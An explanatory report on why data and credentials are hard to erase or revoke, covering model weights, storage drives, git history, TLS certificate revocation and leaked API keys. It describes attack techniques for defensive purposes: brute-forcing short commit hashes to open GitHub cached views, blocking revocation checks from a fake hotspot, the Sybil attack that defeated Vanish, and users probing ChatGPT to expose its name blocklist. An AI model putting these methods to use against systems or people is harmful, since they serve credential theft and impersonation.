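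If a developer trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, the Board's opinion allows national authorities to order the developer to delete part of the dataset, the whole dataset or the model itself. They must choose a proportionate measure. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to the model's use, even if the training was unlawful. The opinion guides the authorities but does not bind the courts.

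### Orders to destroy a model

The United States has no general federal right to erasure, though some states grant one. California's privacy law has stated since 2025 that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it, but the law does not specify how to delete the information from that system.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has instead required some companies to destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, had promised to delete the photos of users who closed their accounts, but it kept them indefinitely. It also used some users' photos to develop face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had developed from them. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms derived from data that an app had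 collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete face-recognition images and the algorithms built on them, and to have its suppliers do the same.

Destroying a model avoids the problem of finding one person's data inside it. It also deters violations by taking away what the company gained from them. But the companies agreed to this in settlements, so these cases are weak evidence of what a court would order against a developer that resisted. The models were also small and cheap to replace. Destroying a large language model because of two lines in a hospital log would affect millions of users, and a European authority would probably find it disproportionate. The FTC's remedy also works only if the company still has the only copies or knows who has the others.

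### Do weights contain copies?

Two courts considered a closely related question in copyright cases within a week of each other in November 2025. In Munich, the music-rights organisation GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the chorus of a song was, and got back the lyrics with some changes. They had switched off web search in the custom agents they used, so the words had to come from the model.

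The court found that the weights contained the lyrics and were therefore a copy in the legal sense. It did not require anyone to identify where in the model each song was. In the translation by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", provided that the text can be reproduced. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and that its answers vary, but this did not persuade the court, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025). German law allows copying for text and data mining, but the court applied this exception only to preparing the training data, not to copies that stay in the model.

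The English court reached the opposite result. Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claims about the model's output after Stability AI blocked the relevant prompts, according to Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025). Its remaining claim was that distributing the model in the UK amounted to importing an "infringing copy". Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026) explains that Getty argued that making the weights in the UK would have infringed its copyright.

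The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but only if it contains a copy. According to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims*, the court held that Stable Diffusion does not contain one because it neither stores nor reproduces Getty's photographs. Exposing the weights to the photographs during training did not make the model an infringing copy.

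The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich judges saw the model output the lyrics, while the English judge had no claims about outputs left to decide. Neither ruling settles what weights contain in general. In 2023, researchers led by Nicholas Carlini extracted about a hundred training images from an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. Most of those images had appeared many times in the training data. A claimant with one of them might have had a stronger case in London. American courts have said little about whether weights are copies. According to Taylor Wessing, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* treated memorization only as a possible threat to book sales and did not address that question.

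Both cases went to appeal. In early statements about its grounds, OpenAI stressed how far the ruling on memorization would reach beyond the company, according to Preiss and Hersey (2025) in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*. That appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026, when the same Munich court ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, as the music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026). The Suno ruling is not final either. In England, the judge let Getty appeal because of the "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models, Tobitt (2025) reports. Getty took its argument to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

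The EU's highest court may decide part of the question first, in a Hungarian case against Google. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot's answers infringe copyright. The judges do not have to follow this advice.

None of these cases gives the hospital's patient a direct claim, because copyright does not protect a bare fact such as a diagnosis. But if higher courts agree that a model's weights contain a memorized song, it will be harder to argue that they don't contain a memorized diagnosis. The method of proof used in the Munich case would help a patient only if the model readily outputs the diagnosis.

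### Is a filter enough?

Retraining is expensive and approximate unlearning is unreliable, so a developer that receives an erasure request will usually prefer to filter the model's answers. Lawyers and regulators disagree about whether filtering counts as erasure.

Supporters of filters can point to search engines. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that Google had to stop showing certain results in searches for a Spanish man's name, although the newspaper pages stayed online. This "right to be forgotten" only makes information harder to find. If Hamburg's authority is right that weights contain no personal data, a model could violate someone's rights only through its answers. Filters already have some legal effect. For example, Getty dropped its claims about Stability AI's output because the company had blocked prompts.

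In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a special rule for sensitive data, such as diagnoses, that remains in a model despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. The developer would have to remove the data. If that took disproportionate effort, the developer could instead prevent the data from affecting the model's outputs or reaching anyone else, so the Commission treated filtering as a substitute for removal.

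Opponents reply that a search engine only points to somebody else's page, while a developer has the information in its own system. The Board's test covers what someone could extract from a model as well as what it normally prints, and a filter offers no protection if an employee or a thief copies the weights. The Munich court issued two bans, one on reproducing the lyrics in the model and one on reproducing them in its answers, and a filter could satisfy only the second. OpenAI told the court that a ban on copies in the model would force it to stop operating in Germany, which suggests that it knew of no practical way to remove the nine songs' lyrics.

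Filters can also cause harm. To block a patient's diagnosis, the provider has to keep the patient's name on a list, at least in scrambled form. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to print certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over false statements about him. Users worked out part of the list by trying names one after another. The block also affected everyone else with the same name. A 2024 complaint by the Austrian privacy group noyb concerned a public figure who had asked OpenAI to correct his date of birth. The company replied that it could not correct the date, and could not block it without blocking other information about him.

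The case for a filter is fairly strong if the model runs only on the provider's servers and the provider also deletes the source text and leaves it out of the next model. The filter then protects the patient against ordinary users until the provider retires the old weights and the information disappears with them. ChatGPT's German users had lost access to one of the two models in the Munich case more than six months before the judgment. The case is much weaker for published weights, which anyone can run without the filter.

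## Why did secure deletion fail so often on ordinary storage?

Deleting the transcript from the hospital programmer's own laptop leaves the patient's name on the disk, even though this should be the easiest copy to destroy because no provider or court has to cooperate. A file system keeps an index of each file's name and where its contents are on the disk. Deleting a file removes its index entry and marks that space as free, which takes almost no time however large the file is. The contents stay there until the computer happens to write something else in the same place. Until then, recovery software can ignore the index and read the disk directly.

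Wei, Grupp and colleagues recovered between 4.3% and 91.3% of the data from solid-state drives, and 99.4% from a USB drive, after an ordinary delete (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, 2011). Engineers have proposed several remedies since the 1990s, but each relied on an assumption about the hardware, or about copies held by other people, that was often false.

### Overwriting and the 35 passes

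The obvious remedy is to overwrite the file before deleting it. Gutmann's 1996 paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* argued that one overwrite might not be enough on a magnetic disk. The write head magnetizes most of a spot but not all of it, so a 1 written over a 0 comes out at roughly 0.95, and a 1 written over another 1 at roughly 1.05. The drive reads both as 1, but someone with better equipment could tell them apart and work out the previous value. A magnetic force microscope could also find old data along the edges of a track, where the head had passed slightly to one side during the overwrite.

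Gutmann proposed flipping each spot on the disk back and forth many times. This is difficult because a drive encodes data before writing it, so the pattern on the disk differs from the one the software sent. He worked out suitable patterns for the three families of encoding then in common use and combined them into a 35-pass sequence, with four passes of random data, 27 of fixed patterns, and four more of random data. Someone who didn't know which encoding a drive used could run all 35 passes and be sure of including the right patterns. For the newest drives, whose encoding was too complex to predict, he recommended using only random data.

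Many people missed that distinction and ran all 35 passes on every drive. In a 2009 message to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann quoted a note he had added to the paper years earlier, in which he complained that people treated the passes as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits". He wrote that no drive needs all 35 because each drive uses only one encoding, and that a few random passes are the best anyone can do on a modern drive. Even if those passes left faint traces of a 10-kilobyte secret, an attacker would have to find them among 80 gigabytes of other erased traces. Wei and colleagues knew of no public demonstration of anyone recovering data in bulk from an overwritten hard disk.

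Overwriting a hard disk therefore works fairly well, but only on the areas that software can reach. When part of the surface becomes unreliable, the drive redirects later reads and writes to a spare area. The old data stays in the bad area, where ordinary write commands can't overwrite it. Gutmann also warned that some drives respond to a format command without writing anything. He concluded that the easiest solution was to keep particularly important secrets, such as encryption keys, from ever reaching the disk. Similarly, a developer can filter text before training instead of trying to remove it from a model afterwards.

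### Drives that write somewhere else

A solid-state drive normally redirects writes. It writes its flash memory in small units called pages. Writing can change a 1 to a 0 but not a 0 to a 1. To restore the 1s, the drive has to erase a whole block, typically 64 to 256 pages, including any that hold files the owner still wants.

When a program overwrites a file on a flash-based drive, the drive writes the new version to fresh pages and updates its internal map to point to them. The computer can then read only the new version, but the old one remains in the flash chips until the drive erases the block that contains it. Overwriting a transcript with random data may therefore store the random data elsewhere on the drive and leave the transcript intact.

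To measure what data remained after erasure, Wei and colleagues wrote recognizable patterns to drives, erased them, took the drives apart and read the chips directly. The drives contained 6% to 25% more flash than advertised, which left plenty of room for old data. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, the researchers found up to 16 stale copies of some of them. Their chip reader cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler one would cost $200.

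They also tested the erase commands that manufacturers build into drives. Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting the standard command. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the researchers could not check the result. Four of the other seven erased everything reliably. Two erased their data only if they had recently been reset, and otherwise reported that the command had failed. The last reported success, but all its data remained and a computer could still open the file system.

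Overwriting a whole drive twice was usually enough, but one drive still held about a gigabyte of old data after 20 passes. Erasing a single file was much harder. None of the 13 published methods tested, including Gutmann's, worked every time. In their worst runs on solid-state drives, the methods left between about 4% and 76% of the file. Gutmann's 35 passes left up to 4.3% on the solid-state drives and 71.7% on a USB drive. Overwriting all the free space 100 times still left most of the deleted data. Demagnetizing, which ruins a hard disk, had no effect on the chips because flash doesn't store data magnetically.

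Results from twelve drives from around 2010 are weak evidence of how often erase commands fail today. The problem with overwriting single files is more lasting because it comes from how flash works. Wei and colleagues proposed that the drive itself wipe an old page by turning all its remaining 1s into 0s. In simulations, this added little overhead on chips that store one bit per cell. On denser chips it could be very slow, and on several of them repeated wiping caused errors in neighbouring data.

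### Destroying the key instead

Cryptographic erasure removes the need to find old pages. If the drive encrypts everything it writes, destroying the key makes all of its data unreadable, including stale copies and data in bad sectors. One of the drives that Wei and colleagues examined did this in less than a second.

Destroying an encrypted drive's key means erasing a few dozen bytes instead of a terabyte, but the key also has to be stored somewhere. If the drive keeps it in flash, stale copies could remain, as with any other data. Wei and colleagues thought it too optimistic to trust manufacturers to destroy keys properly when some had implemented the ordinary erase command incorrectly. Their test also couldn't verify erasure on encrypted drives, because the data on the chips looks equally random whether or not the key survives. They preferred that the drive destroy the key and then erase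 every block, so that an inspector could at least check the blocks.

The main American guidance on erasing storage is SP 800-88, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its second revision (2025) defines sanitization as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so a determined attacker with more resources might still recover the data. It mostly covers how an organisation should run an erasure programme. For the technical details of most methods, it now refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or a standard that the organisation has approved itself.

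The exception is cryptographic erasure, for which NIST kept its own guidelines and added advice on which kinds of keys are suitable, how to destroy them, and when an organisation may rely on keys it manages outside the device. According to BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software, the revision warns that cryptographic erasure may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the keys or deposited them with a third party. The method also works only if the drive encrypted all the sensitive data. If the programmer switches on encryption after saving the transcript, destroying the key later won't affect any older, unencrypted pages still on the drive.

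Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* also separates verification, which checks that the erase operation finished, from validation, which checks that the data is effectively gone. The drive that reported success but kept all its data would have passed a check of its completion message.

### Messages that were supposed to expire

All these methods require control of the device. In 2009, Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington tried to remove that requirement. Their paper, *Vanish*, describes a woman, Ann, who emails a friend about a possible divorce and worries that her husband's lawyer will later obtain the email from the provider's archive. She cannot delete the provider's copies, but if they were encrypted and the key disappeared by itself, they would all become unreadable at once.

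Vanish encrypted each message with a random key, deleted the local copy of the key and split it into pieces using Shamir secret sharing. To let any two pieces restore the key, this method picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and uses points on that line as the pieces. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. The method uses curves when more than two pieces are required. By default, Vanish made ten pieces, any seven of which could restore the key.

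It scattered the pieces across Vuze, a file-sharing network of about a million computers that deleted stored entries after eight hours. The message carried a code for finding the pieces. Once more than three pieces had expired, nobody could read the message, even with a perfect copy of the email and all of Ann's passwords.

This was safe only if nobody copied the pieces during those eight hours. The Vanish team had estimated that an attacker who joined the network under many identities to copy them would spend $860,000 a year. *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) showed how to do it for far less. Vuze copied each entry to up to 20 computers, and it immediately sent a newcomer the entries that belonged near its position in the network. An attacker could therefore join, collect what arrived, leave after three minutes and rejoin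 elsewhere, occupying 160 positions in eight hours. Running 544 false identities at a time in this way had the same effect as the 87,000 continuous ones that the Vanish team had assumed were necessary.

The attacker also didn't need every piece. If $p$ is the chance of having copied any one of them, the chance of having at least seven out of ten is

$$P=\sum_{i=7}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i}$$

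The attacker's chance of collecting enough pieces is 17% when $p$ is 50%, but 88% when $p$ is 80% and almost 99% when $p$ is 90%. The spare pieces that protected Ann against losing her message too early also made up for the pieces the attacker missed. Wolchok and colleagues tested a simple version of the attack on 104 messages they had planted. They collected 957 of the 1,040 pieces and decrypted all 104 messages. They calculated that an improved version could recover 99% of all Vanish messages for $5,900 a year, and that storing everything that looked like a piece of a key would cost less than $80. Requiring 45 pieces out of 50 would have raised the $5,900 to only about $9,000.

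Vanish depended on Vuze, a network built for file sharing. Vuze made many copies of each entry so that it would survive when computers dropped out, but Vanish needed as few copies as possible. The University of Washington team conceded that the network had not been adequately protected, worked with Vuze's developers to limit the copying, and released a version that split keys between two networks. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that any public network of this kind could be made safe enough. They also worried that people who trusted the expiry date would write things they would otherwise have left out.

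Even if Vanish had worked perfectly, it would have protected only the encrypted copies. Geambasu and colleagues assumed that Ann could trust her friend not to print the message or save it as ordinary text. Today, a friend who lets an AI assistant read her mail could unintentionally break that assumption, because the decrypted message would enter the assistant's context and perhaps its memory and the provider's logs.

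### A key in the git history

Git keeps old versions of a project on purpose. Every commit records the project's state and has a hash, an identifier that git computes from the commit's contents and the previous commit's hash. If a developer commits a file containing the hospital's AWS key and removes the key in the next commit, the earlier commit still contains it.

To remove the key from the history, the developer has to rewrite that commit, which changes its hash and the hash of every later commit. Uploading the rewritten history to GitHub replaces the main copy, but GitHub warns that the old commits may remain accessible in forks (copies of the repository under other accounts), through pull requests that refer to them, and in cached pages that GitHub still shows to anyone who has a commit's hash.

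A full hash is too long to guess, but GitGuardian's *Demystifying GitHub Cached Views* reports that the first four characters are enough to open a cached view. Each character has 16 possible values, so an attacker can try all 65,536 combinations in about half a day. According to a forum post, *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, data from deleted forks and repositories also stays accessible by design. The post recommends changing whatever leaked and warns that if you can't change it, "you're probably in trouble".

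GitHub's advice to start by revoking or rotating an exposed credential reflects the same distinction, and so does its support policy. Its support staff can permanently delete cached views and references in pull requests, but they will do so only if they decide that rotating credentials can't remove the risk. They would probably refuse to help with the AWS key but might agree to help with the diagnosis. Removing the data from forks is up to the forks' owners, and GitHub won't provide their contact details.

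### What carries over to weights and context

The same kinds of failure recur in AI systems:

| Failure | Ordinary storage | Weights | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden copies | Stale pages in a solid-state drive; git clones, forks and cached views | The same fact in other training documents; downloaded weights and models built from them | Transcripts, memory notes, summaries and provider logs |
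| A layer below the command | The drive sends an overwrite to fresh cells and keeps the old ones | Unlearning changes the model's answers, but attackers can often recover the facts | Deleting a message leaves later cache entries and replies that depend on it |
| No way to verify | A drive reports success and keeps everything; nobody can see whether an encrypted drive destroyed its key | A failed attack does not prove that the information is gone | The user cannot inspect the provider's servers |

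Unlike an AI model, a disk holds each piece of data in particular cells, even when the drive hides which ones. Wei and colleagues could therefore take a drive apart, search every chip for the pattern they had written, and know whether the erase command had worked. A developer cannot search a model's weights for a diagnosis in this way. In the July 2025 draft of the NIST guidance, Chandramouli and Hibbard presume that an organisation can identify where its information is. A developer can do that for its training files but not for a fact inside the model.

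Some dense flash chips had a small-scale version of this problem. Each transistor held two bits that belonged to different pages, so wiping a given page always corrupted the same other page. The drive could therefore move that other page's data elsewhere first. A model has no such pairs, because every training document can affect the same weights.

This also limits the storage remedies. A developer can encrypt the file that contains the weights and later destroy the key, but that erases the entire model, because no key covers only the diagnosis. Another remedy for an untrusted disk is to copy the files worth keeping to a new one and shred the old one. This doesn't work for a model because its developer cannot copy out everything except one fact. The nearest equivalent, distilling the model into fresh weights, takes a large part of the computation of a new training run.

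Model weights are safer than a disk in one respect. A file that survives on a disk is usually an exact copy that anyone who finds it can read, but when a model is trained on a line only once, its weights often retain too little of the line for any known attack to recover.

Context is more like a disk, since the text sits at known positions, and agent memory can use cryptographic erasure, as Linera does. Unlike a disk, though, a conversation can contain rephrased versions of the same information. Searching an unencrypted disk for the patient's name and "HIV" will find every ordinary copy of the log line, but the same search of a conversation would miss a reply that only mentions when the patient should take antiretroviral drugs.

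## Why did revoking credentials fail so often, and what replaced it?

Revoking a credential makes every copy of it useless only if the systems that accept it detect the revocation, and web browsers often didn't. API keys don't have this problem, but their owners often fail to revoke them.

### How a browser checks a certificate

Suppose the hospital programmer's log had also contained the private key of the hospital's website. A website's certificate is a public statement, signed by a certificate authority (CA), that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. The website uses the matching private key at the start of each connection to prove that it is the site named in the certificate. Anyone who copies the private key can set up a fake hospital site, present the genuine certificate and collect patients' passwords.

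A browser checks the CA's signature on the certificate, then the signature on the CA's own certificate, and so on up to a root certificate it already trusts. It can do this without contacting the CA, so the certificate works until it expires unless the browser finds out that the CA has revoked it.

CAs have announced revocations in two ways. One is a certificate revocation list, a signed file that gives each revoked certificate's serial number, the time of revocation and sometimes a reason. The other is a live status check using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). The browser queries the CA about one certificate and receives a signed answer, usually valid for a few days.

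### When the check gets no answer

When a browser gets no answer to a status check, it can refuse the connection (hard-fail) or accept the certificate anyway (soft-fail). *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, explains why browsers chose soft-fail. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block all other traffic, including status checks, until a guest logs in on a secure page, so a hard-fail browser could never open the login page. Hard-fail would also let an attacker take thousands of websites offline by overloading one CA's status server.

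But soft-fail gives no protection against an attacker who can block the check. To use the hospital's stolen key, an attacker has to get between a patient and the real website, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. The patient's status checks also pass through that hotspot, so the attacker can drop them. When the browser gets no answer, it accepts the revoked certificate.

Some attackers can redirect the hospital's traffic without controlling the patient's connection, perhaps by changing the record that links the hospital's domain name to its server. They can't block the check, but they can save a "still valid" answer from before the revocation and send it with the certificate until that answer expires. They can also request a new certificate, since CAs verify ownership by checking who controls the domain.

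In ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), Langley compared soft-fail checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Kirk Hall, who worked for certificate authorities, argued that even if 10% of checks got no answer, the other 90% could still warn users, which would be a great improvement. Markham (2017), replying for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, in *Certificate lifetimes*, quoted the seat-belt comparison. Hall's 90% applies to ordinary connections, where failures are accidental, but an attacker with a fake hotspot can make every check fail. Hall's argument works better for signed programs that arrive by email, because the sender usually can't control the recipient's network, and Langley himself made an exception for that case.

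Even successful checks were slow, taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average in 2012. Each check also revealed to the CA which site a person at a given internet address was visiting. Langley announced that Chrome would stop making most of these checks and would instead download a short list of important revocations through its update system. An attacker can defeat a downloaded list only by blocking every update between the revocation and the attack, which is much harder than blocking one check.

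### Heartbleed

All of this assumes that the website's owner asks the CA to revoke the certificate. Owners often don't, as became clear after a flaw called Heartbleed was made public on April 7, 2014.

The flaw was in OpenSSL, encryption software that many web servers use. OpenSSL lets a visitor's computer test a connection by sending a short text and its length, and the server sends the text back. Faulty versions didn't check the stated length. If someone sent one byte and claimed that it was 65,000 bytes long, the server returned that byte followed by whatever came next in its memory, which could include the private key. Servers kept no record of these requests, and the flaw was more than two years old, so owners had to assume that someone had their keys. They needed to update OpenSSL, get a new certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

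*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues) examined the certificates of the million most popular websites and found 107,712 whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed. About three weeks after the flaw was announced, owners had fixed the software behind roughly 90% of the affected certificates, but had replaced only 26.7% of the certificates and revoked fewer than 13%.

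The researchers fitted a curve to the share of exposed certificates that remained unrevoked $x$ days after the announcement:

$$0.830+0.179\,e^{-0.073x}$$

The second term halves about every nine and a half days, so the curve flattens at 83%. Three weeks of data can't establish the final figure, but by the end of April the number of domains revoking certificates each day had fallen most of the way back to its usual level, so most owners who were going to revoke a certificate because of Heartbleed had probably done so.

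Replacing a certificate often protected owners less than they may have thought. Owners who replaced certificates because of Heartbleed left 60% of the old ones unrevoked, so a thief could keep using them. In 4.1% of these replacements, owners requested the new certificate for the same key, which may have been stolen.

Revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that people were the bottleneck. The CAs' equipment was keeping up, since 95% of their revocation lists were less than a day old. Zhang and colleagues also asked a few administrators what they had done, and seven replied. Some had seen no need to revoke anything because they had updated their software quickly, although updating did nothing about keys stolen earlier. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

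### Letting certificates expire

Every certificate contains an expiry date, which a browser can check against its own clock without contacting a server. Langley wrote in 2014 that if certificates lasted only a few days, "revocation would take care of itself".

CAs resisted shorter certificate lifetimes for years. In 2020 Apple forced them to accept a 398-day limit, according to Ivan Ristić, who writes a newsletter on web security. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers set the rules for public certificates, voted to reduce the limit to 47 days by 2029. *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records 25 CAs in favour, none against and five abstentions. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted in favour.

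The ballot text calls it "untenable" to rely on revocation alone, because CAs don't consistently revoke certificates on time even when the rules require it, whereas expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". It also gives reasons for shorter lifetimes that are unrelated to stolen keys. For example, someone who sells a domain may still hold a valid certificate for it, and a shorter lifetime reduces the time the buyer is exposed.

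Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates, is moving ahead of the schedule:

| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| February 10, 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 16, 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

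In December 2026, a new certificate can still last more than six months. Since January, Let's Encrypt has also offered everyone certificates that last 160 hours, or just over six days. McPherrin (2026) explains in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that they reduce how long a stolen key is useful from as much as 90 days to less than a week. Website owners have to choose them, and Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default. Ristić (2026) reports in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* that a new type of certificate, designed to withstand quantum computers, will probably have a seven-day limit from the start.

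Let's Encrypt shut down its live status checks on August 6, 2025, but still publishes revocation lists. At that year's peak, it answered about 340 billion status requests a month, according to *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025). The main reason for the shutdown was privacy, because even a certificate authority that keeps no record of who visits which site could be legally forced to start keeping one. Google's certificate authority postponed the same step until May 2026 after some customers asked for more time, according to *October 2025* (Google Trust Services, 2025).

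Shorter lifetimes also make it easier to retire old technology. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will reject certificates from CAs that sign with a common type of key called P-256. *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026) reports that about a quarter of unexpired certificates depend on such a key, but nearly all will expire before the deadline. CAs can switch keys at the next renewal and will have few certificates to replace early.

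A certificate's expiry stops a thief who has its private key only if the replacement certificate uses a new key. Before Heartbleed, up to 53% of replacement certificates reused the old key. Since certificates are public, a thief who has that key can download the new certificate and keep impersonating the site.

### Revocation lists that fit in a browser

Mozilla has meanwhile made revocation itself work better. Since version 137, desktop Firefox has downloaded a compressed record of all revoked certificates, using a method called CRLite. The CAs' full lists total about 300 megabytes, too much for every user to download each day. The compressed version takes about 300 kilobytes a day, according to Mozilla's *CRLite*.

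The compression uses two filters. The first is very small but wrongly flags some valid certificates as revoked. Public logs list the certificates that CAs have issued, so Mozilla can find these mistakes in advance and correct them with the second filter. Firefox updates the data every 12 hours and checks it on the user's computer, so an attacker has no live request to block and the CA doesn't learn which sites the user visits.

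Chrome's list is about twice as large as Firefox's daily download but contains only about 35,000 of the four million revocations, because Google picks the ones that seem important. Mozilla argues that nobody can reliably identify the important ones. CAs give no reason for about half of all revocations, and after Heartbleed they marked very few as involving a stolen key.

Google's approach works well for emergencies. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that eight of the CA eMudhra's signing keys were easy to guess, including one that was the number 4. Anyone who guessed a key could issue a certificate for any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked all eight CA certificates the same day, and Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) says that Chrome users didn't need to restart or update their browsers. Shorter lifetimes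 for website certificates would not have helped, because an attacker with a CA's key can keep issuing new ones. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), Chrome also used its list that autumn against certificates that attackers had obtained by hijacking domains under .gh, .sl and .as, the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa.

Most other software kept trusting the eMudhra certificates until an update removed them. OpenSSL doesn't check for revocation by default, and neither do many tools that rely on it, including curl, a download program that developers and coding agents often use. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* that curl now uses CRLite data to refuse revoked certificates on version 26.10 of the Ubuntu operating system. Ubuntu's developers plan to add the check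 to OpenSSL in version 27.04, which would extend it to most of the more than 1,000 software packages that use OpenSSL directly.

Lists and short lifetimes work best together. If the hospital notices the leaked key and revokes its certificate, the list protects Firefox users within about a day, whereas relying on expiry alone could leave a six-day certificate usable for most of a week. If nobody notices the leak, the list doesn't help, but the certificate still expires. Mozilla supports both, and shorter lifetimes shrink its list because revoked certificates can be dropped once they expire.

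### Leaked API keys that still work

An API key is easier to cut off than a certificate. AWS checks the hospital's access key against its own records, so a thief has no separate status check to block.

Even so, leaked keys often keep working for years. GitGuardian searches public code repositories for secrets and tests whether they work. *Service Account Credential Rotation* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that 64% of the valid secrets GitGuardian found in 2022 were still active when it retested them in January 2026. Many owners probably revoked their secrets soon after the leak and the rest never did, as with Heartbleed. If owners had instead revoked them at a steady rate, it would have been only about 12% a year.

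GitGuardian sells software for finding and replacing leaked secrets, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Its sample also leaves out keys that owners revoked before its first test, so it overstates the share of leaked keys that still work. A working key may also give access only to an abandoned test account. But testing whether a key works gives a clear result, and even if the true share were half as large, many leaked keys would remain usable for years.

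Owners often hesitate to revoke a key because they don't know what will break. Someone may have copied the same key into three repositories, two password stores and an old script that nobody remembers. GitGuardian's article in The Hacker News, *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (2026), describes security engineers who can see that a key is dangerous but not which services depend on it. The developers who could find out are busy with other work. The article therefore recommends revoking the old key only after every program has switched to the new one.

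GitHub puts more weight on speed, advising owners to revoke or rotate an exposed secret before doing anything else. Speed usually matters more for a key that has been on a public website, because a thief can use the key while the owner is switching to a new one. AWS offers a compromise by letting owners deactivate a key, see what stops working, and reactivate it if the damage is too great.

### The second attack on Microsoft's repositories

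In mid-May 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious software packages in Microsoft's name on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The credentials were GitHub Actions secrets, which GitHub stores for the automated jobs that test and publish a project's code. PyPI soon removed the packages. About a month later, attackers broke into 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories and planted a worm that steals credentials.

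According to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*, Microsoft had apparently never rotated the secrets from the first attack, and the same group seems to have used them again. GitHub disabled the repositories, 49 of which belonged to Microsoft's cloud service Azure. Other companies' automated jobs also stopped working because they loaded code from one of the disabled repositories.

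The claim about rotation comes from outside researchers. In the statement TechRadar quotes, Microsoft said it had removed some repositories and notified "a small number of customers", but did not mention the credentials. The attackers might instead have stolen new ones. If the researchers are right, removing the malicious packages dealt with the visible damage but left the attackers' access in place.

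### The case against changing credentials on a schedule

Microsoft had reason to replace its secrets because somebody had already misused them. Many organisations also replace credentials at fixed intervals without any sign of a leak. Critics say this causes outages and achieves little.

Mistakes in renewing or replacing credentials have caused real outages. In December 2018, an expired certificate in software from the network supplier Ericsson cut off mobile data for more than 30 million people in Britain, most of them customers of the operator O2. Microsoft's chat service Teams went down for about three hours in February 2020 because someone had forgotten to renew a certificate. In March 2025, engineers at the internet company Cloudflare rotated the credentials of its storage service, but installed the new ones in the wrong environment and then deleted the old ones. Customers could not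 save any data for about an hour. Encryption Consulting's *Stronger Security with TLS Certificates in 47-day Validity by 2029* states that 72% of organisations had at least one certificate-related outage within a year, although the firm sells services meant to prevent them.

Even a small error rate adds up. If a hospital has 500 keys and replaces each one every 90 days, it makes about 2,000 changes a year. If one in a thousand goes wrong, it will have about two outages a year.

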